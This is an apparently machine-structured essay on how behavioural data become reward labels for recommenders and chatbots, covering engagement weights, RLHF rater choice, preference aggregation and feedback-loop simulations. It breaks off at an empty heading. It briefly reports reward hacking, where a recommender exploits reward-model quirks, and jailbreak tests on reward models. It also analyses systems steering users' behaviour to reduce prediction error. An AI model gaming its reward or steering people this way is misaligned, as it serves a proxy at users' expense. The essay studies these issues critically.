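# Behavioural data collection for AI systems and the risk of exploitation by platforms and states

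## How behaviour becomes training data

Behavioural data are records of what people do, rather than what they say about themselves. Examples include clicks, purchases, pauses over a photograph, the path a phone takes across a city and the rhythm of someone's typing. Companies once kept such records mainly to bill customers and fix products. Now developers also use them to train machine-learning systems that predict what a person will do next, choose what that person sees, or carry out tasks the way people do. Critics worry that this makes people more alike or more obedient, and that companies and governments can use the records against the people they describe.

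Recommender systems, which pick the next video, song or product, show most clearly how behaviour becomes training data. Their engineers divide the data they collect into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour taken as a sign of preference, such as a click or a finished video. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes explicit feedback as clear but scarce, because most users don't bother to rate things consistently, and implicit feedback as abundant but noisy. A click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and someone who never clicked on an item may never have seen it.

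Someone has to decide what counts as good before either kind can train a system to prefer one thing over another. A reward label is a mark or number that developers attach to a behaviour or a system's output to represent how good it was. The number often comes from engagement, meaning how much people click, watch, reply or return. To score new outputs that nobody has judged, developers can train a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgements to predict the reward an output would get.

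### Three videos

Suppose a woman watches three clips on a short-video app. She leaves a 15-second dance after 12 seconds. She watches 55 seconds of a 60-second lesson on mending a bicycle tyre. She then watches 20 seconds of a 60-second political speech before pressing "dislike".

A short-video app logs the length of each clip, how many seconds of it the user played and the button they pressed. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) describes the seconds played, or watch time, as the primary engagement feedback on short-video platforms, since the platforms log it for nearly every video they show.

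Next comes the label. Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose short-video feeds reach 400 million people a day, has published its rule in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). Raw seconds would favour long videos, so the company's engineers compare each view with the same person's past views of videos of similar length. They sort past videos into bands of length and compute a score:

q = (past plays in the band that lasted no longer than this one) ÷ (all past plays in the band)

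If half of the woman's earlier plays of very short clips ended within 12 seconds, the dance scores 0.5. If 95% of her earlier plays of minute-long clips ended within 55 seconds, the tyre lesson scores 0.95. Views in the top quarter of scores in a training batch are labelled +1. A view is labelled −1 if the user pressed "dislike", whatever its score. All other views are labelled 0 and are not used in training. If the top quarter starts at 0.8, the lesson gets +1, the dance 0 and the speech −1.

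A different rule would have labelled the woman's same behaviour differently. The production system in *RECAP* (2026) counts a view as "effective" if it lasts more than 7 seconds or reaches the end of the video. By that standard, all three clips received an effective view, including the speech she disliked.

Training then makes the model more likely to recommend clips like the tyre lesson to someone with her history, and less likely to recommend clips like the speech. After the company deploys the new version, her next session includes more repair lessons, and she watches some of them, partly because the app offers them. The app logs those views too, and developers use them as further evidence of her taste in the next round of training. This is a feedback loop, because developers retrain the system on behaviour it shaped.

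Kuaishou's engineers deliberately built such a loop and measured its effect. Once OneRec was choosing videos for a quarter of the traffic, they compared two training sets of about the same size, one with only responses to the older system's recommendations and one that also included responses to OneRec's own. Adding OneRec's own data increased the gain in time spent in the main app, relative to the previous version, from 0.165% to 0.227%. It also turned a 0.9% fall in videos viewed into a 0.7% rise, though the gain in watch time shrank from 1.05% to 0.65%. The engineers interpreted these results as a sign that the model fits its users better. The results could also partly reflect preference shift, a change in what people want that the system itself has caused. Minutes and views can't distinguish between the two, and much of the dispute over behavioural training is about which is happening.

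The experiments show that the choice of reward changes what people go on to do. Kuaishou also tested a version that learned from a reward model blending several goals. That version raised comments on the main app by 15.5% over the previous system and time in the app by 0.27%. The version with watch-time labels raised comments by only 0.9% and time in the app by 0.30%. The engineers had another reason to prefer direct feedback, which is that a recommender can earn high predicted rewards by exploiting quirks in a reward model without serving anyone better. This failure is known as reward hacking.

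Users also try to influence the feedback loop. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many of them deliberately clicked or skipped content, expecting the system to adjust its recommendations. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, and it complicates the usual assumption that implicit signals capture unguarded preference. Such steering has some effect, but it may not last. For *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent controlled signals to TikTok from test accounts and found that the feed responded to both explicit and implicit ones. Once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest in a topic, though, the topic came back to dominate many of their feeds.

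### Why developers want behaviour

The simplest reason is quantity. Ordinary use of a product generates implicit feedback all day long, and nobody has to ask for it.

Behaviour also shows how people do things. A manual lists the official steps for filing an expense claim, but a recording of keystrokes and mouse movements also captures the order in which people work, their shortcuts and their corrections. These details are useful to anyone building software that operates a computer. Meta's recording of its own employees is an example of this kind of data collection.

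Platforms also collect data on choices that people make but could not describe. The Mozilla Foundation notes that TikTok tracks watch time to the millisecond, whereas users don't know how long they tend to spend on videos they like. In Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Ali Makhdoumi, a researcher at Duke University's business school, says that platforms with AI know more about consumers' preferences than the consumers do, and can predict the forces behind impulse buying.

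AI's need for data raises privacy risks even before anyone misuses the data. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, analysed 321 documented incidents and concluded that this need worsens some old risks. One is surveillance, because developers have a reason to collect more data. Another is secondary use, where an organisation collects data for one purpose and then uses them for another.

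### Zuboff's theory and the objection to it

Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard scholar of business and technology, popularised the term "surveillance capitalism". In her account, Google first used search records to improve search, then found that unused logs on its servers could be used to predict who would click on which advertisement. In an interview with the Social Science Research Council, Zuboff says she calls these extra data "behavioral surplus" because they were more than the company needed to improve its services.

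Zuboff, in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of the 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, describes how machine learning turns behavioral surplus into "prediction products", forecasts of what people will feel, think and do. Companies sell these in "behavioral futures markets", where forecasts are worth more the closer they come to certainty. The first buyers were advertisers, but anyone with an interest in how people will act could potentially become one.

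The theory then moves from prediction to control, because a company can make its forecasts more accurate by pushing people towards what it has forecast, as well as by collecting more data. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) puts this in statistical terms. The error of a prediction is e = y − ŷ, where y is what the person does and ŷ is the forecast. Data scientists normally treat y as fixed and improve ŷ, but a platform that can influence its users can also shrink the error by moving y towards ŷ. Users then become more predictable and possibly more homogeneous, and a poor model can look like a good one. This can also harm users. If the maker of a stress-reduction app buys forecasts of which users are at high risk, the platform selling those forecasts could improve its accuracy by making the high-risk users worse.

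Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. Their analysis shows that platforms have an incentive to do it and a mechanism for doing it. It does not establish how strong that mechanism is in practice, which is the question Zuboff's critics focus on.

In *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*, the writer and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow says the theory gives technology companies far too much credit. He points out that its proponents distrust nearly everything these companies say about themselves, yet believe their sales pitches to advertisers. Heavy spending on targeted advertising doesn't prove that it works, since the spending could reflect a popular delusion or monopoly power. He argues that much of what looks like persuasion is segmenting, which means finding people who were already receptive. Showing nappies to new parents, for example, doesn't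 control their minds. Other cases are fraud or come from dominance. Most people read only the top search results, so a company that handles more than 86% of searches shapes beliefs by choosing the order of results.

In *The Surveillance Business*, Rob Lucas argues that total certainty about what people will buy would undermine itself, because advertisers compete for the same finite incomes and a guaranteed sale for one company leaves less for the rest. He also doubts that "surplus" describes a distinct kind of data, because the same record can improve a search engine and target an advertisement. That seems right, and it makes "surplus" an awkward measure of wrongdoing. It is safer to ask what an organisation does with a record than whether it needed the record.

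The objection is strong against the claim that companies can make people do whatever they like, but weaker against claims of smaller effects. In its final test, OneRec-V2 increased time in Kuaishou's main app by 0.467%, or about 17 seconds for someone who spends an hour there. This effect is small, but the test compared OneRec-V2 with a system the company had already optimised, so it doesn't show how much the app as a whole changes people's habits. Doctorow also does not deny that surveillance alters behaviour. In a summary of his argument for Boing Boing (2020), he warns that the dossiers companies compile can be used to "compromise and neutralize opposition to the status quo", which doesn't require skill at persuasion.

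### Becoming alike and falling into line

Homogenisation and conformity are often confused in this debate. Homogenisation means people's behaviour or a model's outputs become more alike. Conformity means people adjust their behaviour towards what they think others expect or approve of. Two strangers who pick up the same song because both their feeds played it have become more alike without conforming. A clerk who keeps typing through a quiet hour because software counts keystrokes is conforming. Conformity can even make a population more varied if its members belong to groups with different expectations.

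Behavioural data could lead to these outcomes by three routes:

- A system narrows what people see. TikTok itself acknowledges the risk of "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos", and says that it mixes in unfamiliar material to counter it. A narrow feed doesn't automatically make people alike, however. If one person's feed shrinks to fishing and another's to opera, the two may end up with less in common than before.
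- People censor themselves when they know that someone is watching. The usual term is a chilling effect: people refrain from lawful acts because they fear the consequences of a record. This needs no algorithm that predicts well, or even one that works, as long as people believe in it.
- An authority rewards or punishes behaviour according to a score, as the designers of state scoring systems intend. Here people may comply for the plain reason that compliance pays.

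Each of these needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment on video feeds provides little evidence about whether people avoid a protest because of cameras.

### When personalisation becomes exploitation

Behavioural exploitation means using what is learned from people's behaviour to steer, penalise or profit from them against their interests. The conflict with their interests distinguishes it from ordinary personalisation, which also steers people and makes money. For example, a shop that remembers a customer's shoe size uses behavioural data to sell shoes, and the customer is probably glad of it.

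*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models how a platform's knowledge of its products can help or harm users. The platform repeatedly offers one of several products to a user who only slowly discovers how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and AI lets the platform learn which ones. If the gloss wears off quickly, the user gains from the platform's knowledge. If it lasts, the platform can profit by pushing glossy products, leaving the user worse off. A larger range of products can make things worse, since it gives the platform more low-quality, glossy ones to offer. These results are theorems about an idealised market and don't show how often real platforms behave this way, but they suggest looking at whether people find out in time that they made a bad choice.

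The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to count as "lawful persuasion" if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent and complies with the relevant law. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives personalised recommendations from transparent algorithms as an example of a permitted practice.

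Secrecy is a useful warning sign of exploitation, but exploitation can also happen openly. Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, adopt a definition of manipulation as covert influence on someone's decisions. A government that openly punishes people based on their phones' location history doesn't manipulate them in this sense, but it still uses their behaviour against them.

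That leaves three claims to test:

1. Training on behaviour makes people more alike or more compliant. Testing this requires a comparison with how the same people, or similar ones, would have behaved otherwise.
2. The labels that mark some behaviour as good carry value judgements. The evidence lies in how developers define those labels, and in what changes when they define them differently.
3. Companies and governments, authoritarian ones above all, can use the records against the people recorded. A documented case is enough to show that this is possible, but not how common it is or how well it works.

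## How reward labels carry value judgements

Before a reward label can train a system, developers decide which behaviour to record, how to interpret it, whose judgement to rely on, and how to combine conflicting judgements. They cannot make these choices from the data alone, because each depends on what the system is supposed to achieve.

### One evening, three rankings

Suppose a man spends an evening on a video app, which logs what he opens and how long he stays. The next morning, the app asks him whether each kind of video was worth his time.

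| Kind of video | Clicks | Minutes watched | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 8 | 6 | Somewhat |
| Strangers arguing | 3 | 40 | Not at all |
| Spanish lessons | 1 | 12 | Completely |

If developers reward clicks, gossip comes first and the Spanish lessons last. If they reward minutes, the arguments come first and gossip last. If they reward his answers, the lessons come first and the arguments last. All three rankings are based on accurate data about the same evening, but training on them leads to very different apps.

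The choice of what to log came even earlier. If he lost an hour of sleep because of the arguments, the app has no record of it, so no reward computed from the log can reflect it.

YouTube went through a similar sequence. Its search and suggestion features originally aimed to increase views. In 2012, YouTube acknowledged that this "rewarded videos that were successful at attracting clicks" and switched to watch time. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube says that views immediately fell by 20%. The company kept the change, though it was a failure by the old standard, because it now had a different one. Later it decided that some watch time was worth more than the rest and began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos that earn four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime".

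The company presented each change as better for viewers, and each may have been. But the 2012 announcement also described a commercial ambition for YouTube to become "the most important media in more people's lives". Watch time served both aims, so the choice of label doesn't show which mattered more.

### What a click is worth

Because implicit feedback is noisy, developers have to decide what each behaviour means. Police make the same kind of judgement when they list behaviours that are supposedly suspicious.

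Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of X, formerly Twitter, in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often reply to things that anger them, and the platform counts the reply as interest. The study shows that engagement and stated values are different measures, and that X's feed follows engagement. It doesn't prove that these users would rather have seen something else, since some people enjoy arguing.

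Even missing behaviour needs interpreting. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube director Beaupré says the company took care not to treat a disabled comment section as evidence that nobody engages with a video.

Most large platforms predict several behaviours at once and add the predictions together:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action, such as liking or replying, and each w is a weight that engineers choose.

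Facebook's weights became public through leaked documents. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 the company's algorithm treated emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five times as valuable as likes. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, one employee warned that this could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

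Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the weight covered all the new reactions, while the headline mentioned only anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that picking a less common reaction shows more interest than pressing the default button. These are good arguments against the idea that Facebook set out to promote anger, but the weight still wasn't neutral, because someone at Facebook decided that a strong reaction deserved more reach than mild approval. The company later cut the weight of "angry" to zero, even though angry users were as engaged as before.

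Twitter published its formula for ranking posts in 2023, which no major platform had done before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* He adds that Twitter kept the weights outside the main code because it changed them so often. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays an early reading of the weights: a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the author answered 75 times as much. Twitter soon revised the numbers. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a like at 0.5, a retweet at 1 and a reply at 13.5, half its earlier value.

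A revision like this can reverse the order of a feed. Suppose the system predicts that a user has a 40% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it. A provocative opinion has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are:

| | Reply worth 27 | Reply worth 13.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.5 × 0.40 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.47 | 0.5 × 0.40 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.335 |
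| Provocative opinion | 0.5 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.29 |

The opinion wins under the original weights and the photograph under the revised ones, although the user's likely behaviour is the same.

Such weights are easy to overinterpret. X released a fuller version of its code in August 2026, as reported in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In that version, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report to moderators has a weight of −234, which led to the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of actions, not counts of what people have done. The weights also partly correct for how common each action is, since reports are so rare that a small weight would hardly affect the ranking.

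Some of the numbers combine a value judgement with a unit conversion, and an outsider can't easily separate the two. Other adjustments are easier to interpret. X adds 15 to the weight of a reply when two users follow each other, which favours conversation between people who already know of one another. In 2023, according to Narayanan, Twitter multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by between two and four, regardless of how users responded to them.

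### Whose judgement counts

Chatbot developers often pay people to read several answers and mark the best one. They train a reward model on these judgements and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reduces the need to interpret clicks, but developers have to choose whose judgements to use.

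Reward labels depend partly on who the raters are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that people's beliefs and identities affect which comments they label as toxic. It also cites a finding that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023) as part of the evidence that reward models can encode a narrow group's preferences as if everyone shared them.

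One response was to record who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that resembled the census. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave, then talked to language models and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating links to the rater's pseudonymous profile, so developers can check how a different mix of raters would change the result. However, all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, which leaves out most of the world's population.

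*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement between raters using alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly what chance would produce. Of the datasets compared, alpha was lowest, at 0.24, for judgements of whether a chatbot's answers were safe, and highest, at 0.44, for politeness. It was 0.27 for judgements of toxic comments. Age strongly predicted toxicity ratings, but demographics predicted safety ratings only weakly. A developer who balanced the panel by age, sex and race would therefore still face most of the disagreement about safety.

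There is also evidence that demographic groups can make quite similar judgements. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), researchers collected about 23,000 judgements of what someone should do in various situations, with ten people judging each situation. All the demographic groups they recorded favoured actions that showed a given trait at about the same rate. Groups with the same average can still disagree about individual cases, and the researchers recommend a broader sample. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every dispute between raters is a dispute between social groups.

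Some variation may be unrelated to identity. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* focuses mainly on changes in the same person during the work. Raters may also share biases, such as a taste for familiar text, and a larger or more diverse panel can't average away a bias that everyone has.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Once the judgements are in, developers have to turn them into a single score. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that people choose between answers with this probability:

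P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. The rewards that best fit these votes differ by

r(A) − r(B) = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. In theory, the best trade-off is

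π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A lower β means a weaker penalty. If the reference model was equally likely to give A or B, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the power of 1/β:

| β | Chance of answer A | Chance of answer B |
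|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With β at 1, the chatbot reproduces the 60/40 split among the raters, but with β at 0.1, the answer that 40 people preferred almost disappears. Real training only approximates the formula, but the direction of the effect is clear. The reward model in this example estimated the split exactly. The developer removed most of the minority's influence by choosing a low β, which looks like a technical setting.

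A gap of 0.405 also does not show why the raters were split. Bradley–Terry training treats the split the same way whether 60 people firmly wanted A and 40 firmly wanted B, or all 100 were undecided and leaned slightly towards A. If the chatbot never gives answer B, undecided raters lose little, whereas 40 people with a firm preference lose what they wanted.

### An election nobody announced

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. They give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention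 the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, but the answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons.

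Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning combines hidden disagreements between people by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. The learned rewards rank options in the same order as these scores, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to fit the data.

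Borda count and majority rule can choose different winners. This happens, for example, when 60 of 100 raters rank three chatbot answers A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters think A is the best answer. If the developer had left out C, A would have won. Developers can therefore change which answer wins by changing which alternatives they show to raters, and they may not realise that this is a decision about values.

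The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 people who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive. It is more worrying when raters are members of the public with a stake in the outcome than when they are contractors paid by the hour.

The same paper shows that preference learning ranks options by average benefit if the hidden influences behave like random noise that affects every option in the same way. Otherwise, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee that ranking, because the data doesn't contain the necessary information. However, average benefit isn't always the better goal, because catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as the paper notes.

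In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, so a system that keeps only the top answer would discard at least one that most raters accepted. The paper uses the year of Malaysia's independence as an illustration, which can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

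The 79% figure is less striking than it sounds. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which is a good reason not to force them to pick one, but it doesn't show that cultural differences produced the pattern. Losing an alternative may also do little harm if the people who liked it were happy with the winner too.

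### Can developers make better judgements?

Some value judgement is unavoidable. A feed has to put something at the top, and even showing posts in chronological order favours people who post often. A label is therefore not illegitimate merely because it contains a value. Most people would probably accept a rule against recommending dangerous medical advice to someone who enjoys it. The useful questions are who chose the values, whether outsiders can see them, and whether the people they affect can challenge them. Developers have tried three main remedies, and the answers differ for each.

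Written rating criteria make the judgement visible, so critics can read the rules and argue with them, which they can't do with an unpublished weight. At YouTube, human evaluators follow public guidelines to assess news and information videos. They consider the speaker's reputation and expertise, and whether the content is misleading, insensitive or potentially harmful. A model learns to imitate their decisions and applies them across the site. The company says openly that these assessments can overrule viewers. Someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but YouTube doesn't want to recommend them. After it began demoting such "borderline" content in 2019, the time non-subscribers in the US spent watching it through recommendations fell by 70%. Even with published guidelines, a word like "insensitive" leaves plenty of room for the evaluator's own views.

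The criteria given to raters also strongly affect what a reward model learns. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness ratings. But the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the jailbreaks, a compromise between the two criteria that neither group of raters had been asked to make.

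Siththaranjan and colleagues' "distributional" reward models preserve the disagreement by estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one. When the researchers judged answers by the low end of the range, so that an answer had to be acceptable by both standards, the jailbreak rate of one version fell to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on the same data. That is a good trade-off for safety, but applied to politics or religion, the same rule could let a small group block any answer it strongly disliked.

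Developers can also model each group of raters separately, then decide how much weight to give each. This makes the aggregation explicit, but someone still has to define the groups and set their weights. This approach works poorly for disagreements that don't follow demographic lines, such as the disputes over safety. It also requires developers to collect sensitive information about raters and link it to their opinions, which creates another record that someone could misuse.

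The last remedy is to ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls that let people choose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein, who worked on the study of X, cautions that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that mostly echo a person's tastes.

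Large platforms now use surveys as well. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking users how well a video matched their interests. The company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they identified as matches really were. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. Because few people answer surveys, the model has to predict everyone else's answers, and it does so partly from behaviour, since its inputs include the main system's predictions of engagement.

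*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) assumes that questionnaire answers directly reflect the user's "true satisfaction". But people may give the answer they would like to be true, and an opinion formed seconds after a video ends may not last until the next morning.

The choice of survey question matters as much as the decision to ask one. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how researchers at Meta compared three questions to find which best predicted whether a user would return the next day. One of them, "Was this video worth your time?", received 76,263 answers. Without any survey answers, the researchers' model was right 78% of the time. Adding the answers to that question left the figure unchanged, while adding answers about how likely people were to return for similar posts raised it to 83%.

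Meta built the question about returning into a test version of its ranking system. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, so users seem to have benefited a little as well. But the researchers had judged the questions by how well they predicted return visits. By that standard, a sincere answer that a video was a waste of time is useful only if it helps predict whether the person will come back.

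## Simulations of systems that retrain on their users' behaviour

Whichever reward label developers choose, they usually apply it to behaviour that an earlier version of the system has already influenced. On a real platform, nobody can see what a particular user would have done without the system. Mathematical models and simulations avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance what each imaginary user likes, but the results then depend on those decisions.

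### Predictions that change their own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. They describe retraining with one equation:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z ~ D(θₜ)

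θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a record of what someone did, and ℓ for the error of the model's prediction. D(θₜ) is the pattern of behaviour once version t of the model is in use. Developers pick the next version by minimising its average error on behaviour that the current version helped to produce. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that D stays the same whatever model is in use.

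The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a video app. Suppose that, without recommendations, 60% of people who cook at home and 40% of everyone else would finish a cookery video. The app promotes the video to people it expects to finish it and demotes it for the rest. This raises or lowers the actual completion rate by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast is above or below 50%.

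| Version | Forecast for home cooks | Home cooks who finish | Forecast for others | Others who finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 62% | 62.4% | 38% | 37.6% |
| Eventually | 62.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

In the last row the forecasts match the data exactly, so retraining does not change the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare such models to echo chambers, because the new data never contradict them. An engineer looking at this app would see perfect forecasts and no sign that the app had produced part of the behaviour it was forecasting.

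The example also shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to make people more alike. The gap between home cooks and everyone else grew from 20 points to 25, even though each group became more predictable.

A developer who understood the loop could reduce the error further by exaggerating the forecasts. If the app forecast 66.7% for home cooks and 33.3% for the others, the real rates would be 63.3% and 36.7%. The forecasts would be wrong by more than three percentage points, but the average squared error would fall from 0.2344 to 0.2333, because behaviour further from an even split is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish "learning", or fitting people as they are, from "steering", or moving them to where the error is lower. Steering is a general version of the incentive that Shmueli and Tafti described.

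Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if behaviour responds mildly enough to changes in the model and the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never stabilise. The basic framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same behaviour, whatever came before it, so it leaves out habits that build up over years, which simulations can include.

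### A hundred imaginary users

Most simulations of feedback loops follow the same steps:

1. The researchers give each simulated user a set of tastes, or estimate them from real records, and write a rule for how users choose.
2. A recommender ranks the available items for each user.
3. The users choose according to the rule, and the program logs their choices.
4. The recommender retrains on the log, and the cycle starts again.
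5. The researchers rerun the whole simulation with one thing changed, such as the recommender or how often it retrains, and compare the results.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call a platform's data "confounded" because a click reflects both what the user likes and what the system displayed. A developer who trains on clicks as if they reflected only preference will mistake some of the system's influence for taste. Later simulations have tested this argument.

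Their simulated communities had 100 users, with ten new items arriving each round. They compared four ordinary recommenders with one that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one with access to how much each user would enjoy every item. They measured how alike two users were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people have each watched ten videos and five are the same, their index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

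Some overlap in what users watch is good, because people with similar tastes should end up with similar videos. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared overlap with the level the ideal recommender produced. When they trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly too alike and then drifted back to the ideal level. When they retrained the recommenders every round, all four ordinary systems pushed overlap above the ideal level, and the overlap kept rising without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. Recommending whatever was most popular increased overlap the most across the whole community.

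Users who got less enjoyment than the ideal system would have given them tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. The researchers suggest that people with unusual tastes are served worse because a recommender represents everyone with a few features, which may not capture what these people like. This result is a correlation among simulated users, but the mechanism is plausible.

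Chaney and colleagues held users' tastes fixed in this simulation, so only their behaviour became more alike. The recommender had a strong influence on that behaviour because the choice rule favoured items near the top of its list. A user would pick the first item over the tenth unless they expected to enjoy the tenth more than six times as much. The researchers based this rule on how clicks fall with position in real lists, and say their results held for other versions of it.

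### Shoppers and listeners

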